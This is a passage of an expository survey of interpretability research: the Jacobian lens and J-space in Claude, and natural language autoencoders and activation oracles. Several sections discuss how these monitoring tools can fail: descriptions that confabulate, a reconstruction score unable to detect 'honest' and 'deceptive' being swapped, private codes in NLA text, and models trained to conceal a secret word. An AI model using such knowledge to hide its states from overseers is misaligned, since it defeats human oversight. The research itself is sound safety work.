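A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general dispositions with the peculiarities of that prompt. In a question about legs, a push towards "spider" may make the model say "eight", though it would not do so in a story about a web. The team therefore averages over tokens, over all the later tokens they can affect, and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

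$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

If a push raises a word's score by 5 in one prompt and has no effect in the other 999, it adds only 0.005 to the average. A push that raises the score by 0.5 in every prompt adds 0.5.

The last step applies $W_U$, the model's own matrix for scoring tokens:

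$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting words by probability gives a list of those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the list at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

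An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. It works well in late layers but often gives fragments of words in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, and tends to show the answer too soon. On one question with the answer "red", it showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". But the Jacobian lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just predict the next token.

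### The J-space

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that belongs to one token. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so these directions can be combined to produce practically any activation. Saying that an activation is a combination of them is therefore informative only if the combination is small. The J-space at a given layer consists of all the points

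$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction for token $i$, $S$ is a small set of tokens, and $k$ is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space.

The formula resembles an SAE's reconstruction, but no explainer is needed for the J-space because every direction already has a token attached. The token is what the direction makes the model more likely to say, which may differ from what an explainer would find in the passages that activate the direction.

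The team estimated how many of these directions are active at once by adding them one by one until the next improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical number was about 25. Beyond what random directions would explain, these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

A list of 25 directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model had read only the word "shark", the list contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words the model had read were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. With an 80-word list from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't yet read. The team concludes that the model represents the category through many of its members.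 An overseer who saw "submarine" and inferred that the model was considering a submarine would be taking the list too literally.

### Swapping one concept for another

In the simplest experiment, the team asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. The team exchanged the "Soccer" and "Rugby" components of the activation, and Claude answered "Rugby". If $V$ contains the two directions, the exchange is

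$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + V\left(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c}\right), \qquad \mathbf{c} = V^{+}\mathbf{h}$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $\mathbf{c}$ gives the amount of each direction in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The method nearly guarantees this result, since the team chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. A better test starts with a representation that researchers found without the lens. The team recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of the variance of this concept vector lay in the J-space. The team then swapped either that part or the remainder, scaled to the same size, while Claude was choosing an item to name.

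A second version tested reasoning with questions like the one about the spider. The team averaged activations from prompts that implied the same unnamed concept, then split the average as before. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
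| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The contrast between 59% and 5% is less surprising than it looks, because the J-space part is defined as the part along directions that strongly influence output. The results on reasoning are harder to explain away. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, though the swap did not add "6" itself. The direction for "ant" might have contained a little of the direction for "6", but swapping the answers directly took effect only at later layers than the animal swap. This suggests the model used the swapped animal to compute the new answer.

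Another experiment shows that a model can be disposed to say a word without being about to say it. The team told Claude that a thought might have been planted in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. While Claude was reading the question, they injected the direction for "lightning". Claude named lightning only when it reached the point of identifying the thought. Across 100 concepts, it identified the injected one in more than half of trials at the most effective strength.

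### Tasks that survive without the J-space

To find out what the J-space is needed for, the team removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to answer. When they removed the most, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence is grammatical and find the odd one out almost as well as before. Its performance on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

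The results for factual recall were mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. With the J-space ablated, Claude kept its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage. But on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, it fell well below Haiku 4.5. Ablation seems to harm recall least when the answer is already on the page. It also did much less damage on school mathematics problems when Claude could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

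A word can also be in the J-space when the model isn't using it for the task. The team gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the J-space about as often during that task as during the others. An overseer who finds a word in the J-space therefore learns that the model could say it, but not whether the model is using it.

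### Using a property without naming it

Claude can also use a property whose name is missing from the J-space. In one test, it read a passage that broke off where an adjective should come. When the team asked for the next word, Claude chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten words at any point in the passage. When the team instead asked what part of speech the next word would be, Claude answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three points in the passage. The same thing happened with verb tense and British spelling. When the team asked for the next word of a British text, Claude chose "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no points in the text.

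If Claude had formed the judgment "this needs an adjective" only when asked, it would be hard to explain why its earlier continuation fitted. There is also direct evidence that Claude represents tense without being asked about it. The team compared activations on past-tense and other sentences to find a direction that tracked tense, then removed the part of that direction that lay in J-space. A real past-tense sentence still moved the activation about six standard deviations along the remaining direction, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

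When the team told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the list, but the equivalent direction for actual Python code hardly responded. Someone who read only the list might think Claude had misidentified the language, when it was following an instruction.

In the second case, the team asked Claude to silently count the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the lists had words such as "lines" and "length" in earlier layers and "forty" in later ones, with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" nearby. In the earlier study of line breaking, a classifier could read such counts only to within about five characters. The neighbouring numbers might be a verbal version of the same imprecision.

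That may be right, but number words also resemble one another, so "fifty" might appear in the list because it is similar to "forty", just as "whale" appears with "shark". "Thirty" is ten away from the true count, which fits this second explanation better than it fits an error of about five. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the listed numbers spread further apart as the count becomes less precise. If they do, a list of several words would convey some of the uncertainty that a single label leaves out.

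Claude doesn't need number words to use a count. When it continued a text of limited width, it broke the lines in about the right place with almost no number words in the J-space. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change where it broke them. When asked for the length of a line, Claude said 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, its answer changed from "F" to "S", although it never wrote the number. The pattern held across eleven passages.

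The team thinks all these tasks use the same underlying information, but doesn't know what brings it into the J-space. Claude might form a new count in order to answer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss earlier Anthropic research in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. In that research, a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. Similarly, a model may report the right count but be wrong about how it produced it.

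### Tacit knowledge and reusable concepts

The team designed its experiments around global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store that many specialized parts of the brain can use. Relating the results to the debate about nonconceptual content is therefore an interpretation, and others are possible.

The adjective case resembles tacit knowledge of grammar. Most people put adjectives in the right place without thinking about parts of speech, and people can do this without ever having heard the word "adjective." Claude, however, has the concept and can apply it to the same passage when asked, so it is more like a grammarian chatting with a friend. Claude's state might still count as nonconceptual if that only requires that Claude can be in the state without using the concepts that specify it. The missing word is only indirect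 evidence for this, because Claude could be using the concept in a form that the lens does not detect.

The cases also differ from the kind of tacit knowledge Dennett described, in which a system acts correctly without storing the rule it follows, because researchers can find the tense and the character count in Claude's activations. In this respect, the tense and the count are more like the zero-crossings in theories of vision. But people cannot report their zero-crossings on request, whereas a question seems to be enough to bring Claude's character count into the J-space. Both the tense and the count are easy to put into words, so neither case suggests that anything is inexpressible.

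Some J-space content also behaves like a concept under Evans's generality constraint, because Claude can reuse it for different purposes. The team replaced the internal representation of "France" with that of "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", so several operations used the same representation. A character count that Claude uses only to break lines is closer to Evans's example of the brain locating a sound, where the information has one use.

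The results varied across 16 kinds of question. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly present, so Claude may represent small numbers along other directions and still be able to reuse them. The swaps also changed only the thing the question was about, so they didn't test whether Claude can recombine properties as freely. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

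Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, suggest in their commentary that it is natural to regard J-space contents as "cognitive and conceptualised". They say this while discussing whether a model could have feelings, and they don't test it. The suggestion is plausible for "France", but the evidence for number words is much weaker.

### What lies outside the J-space

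Since the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, someone might conclude that nine tenths of what the model represents is beyond words. That doesn't follow, because variance measures how much the numbers change and not how much they convey. Suppose one number in an activation is $+3$ or $-3$ depending on whether a text is in English or French, and another is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the speaker is lying. If all the combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1. The number that tracks lying has a tenth of the variance:

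$$\frac{1}{9+1} = 10\%$$

But each number records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it contains half of the information, though this may well be the half that matters to an overseer.

Much of what the lens misses also has an ordinary name that takes more than one token. In the J-space, "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. To address this, the team built directions for about 12,700 common words from the activations just before each word would naturally occur. They used these to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The lens directions for the first fragments of the two names could not do this. Another extension trains a model to propose whole phrases. For a faulty piece of Python code, it gave "delete keys while iterating", which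 describes the bug much better than any single token could. The extensions have faults too. For instance, the word directions sometimes show the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

As another check on what is outside, the team measured how sharply each SAE feature's direction pointed to a few tokens. After excluding features that simply trigger the next word, they found that only about 15% of the dictionary pointed sharply to a few tokens, even in the layers with the most such features. The lowest-scoring features mostly tracked syntax and other bookkeeping, such as the variable in a loop that counts down or the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

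Those two descriptions are short and easy to understand. The model isn't disposed to output "first digit of a page range" when the feature is active, but a person who inspects the feature can describe it that way. The descriptions are automatic labels and could be wrong, as such labels sometimes are, but nothing about the features suggests that a correct description would be hard to write. The descriptions the model is disposed to give of itself are therefore a poor guide to what other people can say about it.

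At some layers and tokens, the team could make no sense of the words at the top of the lens's list. These words might be noise, pieces of longer expressions, or real content that nobody has recognized. Only the last possibility would matter for inexpressible content. The team hasn't measured how often such lists occur or tested the explanations against each other.

### Objections from the commentators

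Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Two of their doubts about an early draft led to new analyses. They pointed out that 25 active concepts would be far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. The word-list experiments partly address this, since they suggest that the active concepts include many related words but few distinct ideas.

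Dehaene and Naccache also questioned whether content enters the J-space all at once, as the theory says it enters awareness. In reply, the team blended the inputs for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it usually settled close to one country or the other, and the J-space part did so more sharply than the rest. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none transition, though they aren't sure that the capacity limits resemble human ones. If reports draw on the later stage, Claude could name one country without indicating that the input was almost evenly balanced. Verbal reports might then omit uncertainty that researchers could still measure in earlier layers.

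Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long agree that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less convinced that these form a single workspace, because separate mechanisms might make different contents available. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the network's components amplify lens directions and pass them on far more than other directions. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects influential directions in the first place, so wide influence alone doesn't show that they belong to one system. They also point out that the vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog", so the J-space can match the model's own concepts only roughly. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the J-space is an approximation and offer the directions for longer words as a partial remedy. They can't yet explain how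 content enters the J-space.

Neel Nanda reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they aren't unique to Claude. In his commentary, he reports early evidence that when Qwen reads an ambiguous sentence, Chinese characters for "what does this mean" become active without anyone asking for them and seem to affect how it processes the sentence. But in some of his prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer. That weakens the timing argument for those prompts, though he still finds the overall case for a kind of working memory compelling.

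Nanda also warns that removing a lens direction removes only part of a concept, so a task that survives ablation may still depend on what remains. And if only one part of the network uses another part's output, information may pass between them along a direction specific to them that the lens doesn't pick up. The team similarly says that practised behaviour may bypass the J-space altogether.

The lens assigns a token to every direction it finds, so it could not have found a wordless part of Claude's workspace even if there were one. This is a further problem for the claim that the model thinks in words. Anthropic describes the workspace as consisting almost entirely of words, and suspects this is because Claude can only produce words. The research paper is more cautious and allows that the account may be incomplete. It also predicts that models that can generate images might develop a visual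 component in their workspace. Testing this would help settle the matter, but researchers would need a different kind of lens.

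## Translating whole activations into sentences

Feature labels and the Jacobian lens both describe an activation as a list of words or short phrases. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole activation into a few English sentences and then rebuilds the activation from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Sentences can express relations that a list leaves out, such as whether the duck is sitting on the capybara. But many of the sentences an NLA writes are false, and an NLA whose sentences are nearly all false can rebuild activations almost as well as one trained in the usual way.

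### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

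Training tries to make that list match the original. If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation scaled to length one, $V$ the verbalizer, $z$ a description that it writes and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Plain copies of the model were a bad starting point because the verbalizer had never been given a mid-network activation in place of a token, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw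 only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might be representing.

Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those with the smallest errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training maximizes

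$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(V \,\Vert\, V_0\right)$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer just after the warm start, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its probabilities for the next token have moved since then, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term would be just as happy with gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers did drift into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

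The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The warm start typically produced an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The models also differ in other ways, but this is an early sign that FVE is a poor guide to how much a reader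 learns from the descriptions.

A verbalizer can also describe a single feature when given the feature's direction instead of an activation. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this informally and sometimes got descriptions that matched the existing labels. When they did the reverse and put ordinary feature labels through the reconstructor, the result was almost never close to the feature's direction. They suspect a flaw in the method, since the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, so this result is weak evidence against the labels.

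### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The best evidence that NLA descriptions pick up something the model uses comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

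The team rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and put both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs gave them a direction for steering:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = R(z_{\text{mouse}}) - R(z_{\text{rabbit}}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert}$$

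With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the push is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team counts the steering as successful only about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in the older Haiku 3.5, where the team could use the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

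The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the steering may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common, even though the edit had not introduced any number for the model to repeat, and a random direction of the same kind had less effect. The behaviour is fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

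### Right theme, wrong details

The descriptions also contain false claims, which researchers call confabulations. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that isn't in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had another model pick out the claims it could check against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about particular people or details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. When the team ran the NLA on each of a text's last ten tokens, claims that recurred from one token to the next were more likely to be true. The team therefore recommends reading for themes and repeated claims, and distrusting details that appear only once.

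A false claim shouldn't help the reconstructor rebuild the activation, so reconstruction error might help identify false claims. The team tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one did, and deleting a related falsehood increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

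Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that most details in a description barely affect how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. The study took 1,517 specific claims from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative and measured the fall in a reconstruction score that runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The original descriptions scored 0.84, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist, and that in this NLA many of the missing details were never in the activation. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences may guess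 at such details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims by rewarding the verbalizer for true ones, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer falsehoods, largely because they contained less information. For an announcement about students of Korean winning Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA invented a student organization at Berkeley promoting a club in Chicago, while the rewarded one described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the reward only in a short final phase worked better. Accuracy rose substantially and the text became only slightly vaguer, although the NLA also became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected by steering.

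### Starting from false descriptions

If the reconstruction objective favoured true descriptions, an NLA should be able to recover from a bad warm start. In summer 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing what Claude wrote in the summaries.

Reinforcement learning quickly removed irrelevant additions. When every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", that sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

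False content was much more durable. The researchers asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false but related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained one NLA on these summaries and another on normal ones, and had Claude judge how many of the resulting claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text.

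| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Training made the normal NLA less truthful and the other NLA only slightly more truthful. At the end, the normal one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other, but their FVEs differed by just 0.02. Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may have been enough for a fair reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to use.

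The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used. By the researchers' account, Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes plausible, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was only 0.61. The fall from 21% to 7.6% may be peculiar to small NLAs, since Anthropic saw no such decline. The comparison between the two warm starts is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the reconstruction score depends little on whether the claims are true. "Plausible" also refers only to the input text, so a false claim about what the model is doing with that text could go unnoticed.

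### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the criterion itself, so that more training won't solve it:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. A text can bring the reconstructor close by identifying the activation, whether or not it is right about what the activation does.
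3. So a high score doesn't show that the text is right about what the activation does.

They imagine a description in two parts. The first lists words on which the state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". This identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstruction. The second describes what the state is for, namely deciding to soften bad news. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. The "night-time" label on the thermostat had the same fault, since it fitted the log but was wrong about the content.

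Šekrst and Geld apply this to Anthropic's deletion test. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test didn't cover claims about the model's processing. They also think a claim's closeness to the text explains the results better than its truth does. Deleting a related falsehood does more damage than deleting an unrelated one because only the related one moves the reconstruction towards the right region.

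The rabbit experiment looks like a counterexample, because editing the text changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter, but hold that "mouse" only sent the reconstructor to a different region. On their view, the steering showed what the state in that region does, and a false description that led to the same region would have scored just as high. This seems right, but it limits the objection to what the score can establish. It doesn't show that claims about the model's processing are usually false, and researchers can test many of them by steering, as Šekrst and Geld propose. The objection is most serious where no independent test exists, for instance when a description says that the model believes it is being evaluated.

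Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a mathematical version. Let $\pi$ be any consistent rewriting of texts that can be undone, such as swapping "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. Build a new NLA from an old one by applying $\pi$ after the verbalizer and undoing it before the reconstructor:

$$V'(\mathbf{h}) = \pi\left(V(\mathbf{h})\right), \qquad R'(z) = R\left(\pi^{-1}(z)\right)$$

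The two changes cancel, so $R'(V'(\mathbf{h})) = R(V(\mathbf{h}))$ and every reconstruction score stays the same. But a person reading the new descriptions would take each honest state for a deceptive one. In practice, the warm start and the style penalty make such a swap unlikely because they tie the words to their ordinary meanings, but the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether they have succeeded.

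Experiments on whether NLAs develop private codes have given mixed results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, which counts against a code hidden in the exact wording. Denamganaï gave the descriptions from one model's NLA to the reconstructor from another's. With Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor was no worse than Qwen's own at telling true accounts from false ones, but with Gemma's it did worse in some tests. In small artificial set-ups where the true content was known, Dingeto found private codes in all five runs of standard training.

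Denamganaï also measured what a reader gets from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false ones that changed one or two of its claims. A judge model then had to find the true account using only the NLA's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation. On Qwen's descriptions, the judge ranked the true account above 61.5% of the false ones. With a description of a different conversation, it still managed 56.3%, because the wording of the accounts gave some of the answer away. The description therefore supplied

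$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

of the possible improvement. For Gemma the figure was about 25%, and for a judge that read the conversation itself it was 92–100%. Telling which of several conversations a description came from was much easier, as Šekrst and Geld would expect.

The comparison puts NLAs at a disadvantage because the researcher kept only false accounts that a judge could reject by reading the conversation, and one activation may not contain all the conversation's details. A simple classifier working directly on the activations did little better than the judge. In a second, more informative test, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint to determine whether it had caused the answer. A classifier could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never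 mentioned the hint. They omitted information that was present in the activation and could be expressed in a short sentence such as "The hint changed the answer."

### Activation oracles and the input text

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes training one on about a million examples, without a reconstructor. Some examples are questions whose answers are known from a hidden instruction to the model, and others ask the oracle to predict the tokens near the activation. An overseer can ask an oracle about one thing directly, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction.

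Both methods face the problem that the overseer usually has the input text already, so a description that only restates it adds nothing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier question-answering method on tasks such as naming a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method answered 64% of questions correctly from the activations. The same language model also scored 64% when given just the input text and the question. With a second model, the scores were 61% from the activations and 68% from the text. The team also recovered much of the input from the activations, so a verbalizer might be reconstructing the text and answering from that. When the verbalizer had learned facts that the model under study hadn't, it tended to make up an answer from what it had learned.

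Oracles seem to have the same weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text, and that the answers were often too vague to disprove. When the researchers asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to address such faults, but describe the resulting capability gains as marginal.

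However, some results can't come from the input. The clearest involve models trained to conceal a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes another case, in which researchers steered a model very slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The oracle detected the steering before it showed in the model's writing, while a language model given the same writing did not detect it.

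Bazzani and Mossing found an intermediate case when they asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text. The activations evidently contain information about the writer that the model can't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model may gain little from the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

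### How text can recover more than the J-space contains

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, yet NLA descriptions recovered 60–80% of the variance in other Claude models. This difference is puzzling if the J-space contains what a model can put into words. The reconstructor probably fills in a lot of information that is not in the text, though this is an inference from separate studies, which did not measure it.

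Suppose an activation consists of ten numbers, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The first records whether the text is a legal contract. The next six record typical features of contracts, such as long sentences and numbered clauses, and in this simplified world they always have the same sign as the first. The last three vary independently. A description that says only "contract" or "not a contract" states one number out of ten, but a reconstructor that has learned the pattern gets seven of them right. Its best guess for the other three is their average, 0, which gives an error of 1 for each:

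$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{3}{10} = 0.7$$

A method that looked only along the direction for "contract" would find 10% of the variance. Both figures would be correct.

Real reconstructors can do this well because they are copies of the model's own first layers. When one processes a description full of legal phrases, it computes much of what the original model computed when processing a contract. Even if the description never mentions tense, the reconstructor will represent the past tense if the description quotes a phrase in it. Bazzani and Mossing trained one reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA with access to the activations at those 12 tokens reached about 0.8. In the study of false warm starts, an NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67, close to the full version's 0.70. A few words of context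 can therefore account for most of the FVE, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that a description expresses 70% of an activation's content.

The missing 20–40% is just as hard to interpret. Some of it may be content that no description could convey, but there are ordinary reasons for it too. The FVE was still rising with training, the descriptions are short, and the reconstructor makes errors. Training also gives the verbalizer little reward for mentioning something that does little for the reconstruction. As Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs trained for longer, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about two things that are easy to state, the period of a book and the method Qwen used to solve a mathematics problem. In one of Dingeto's artificial set-ups, a classifier could read certain facts from the activations 55–72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated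 them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

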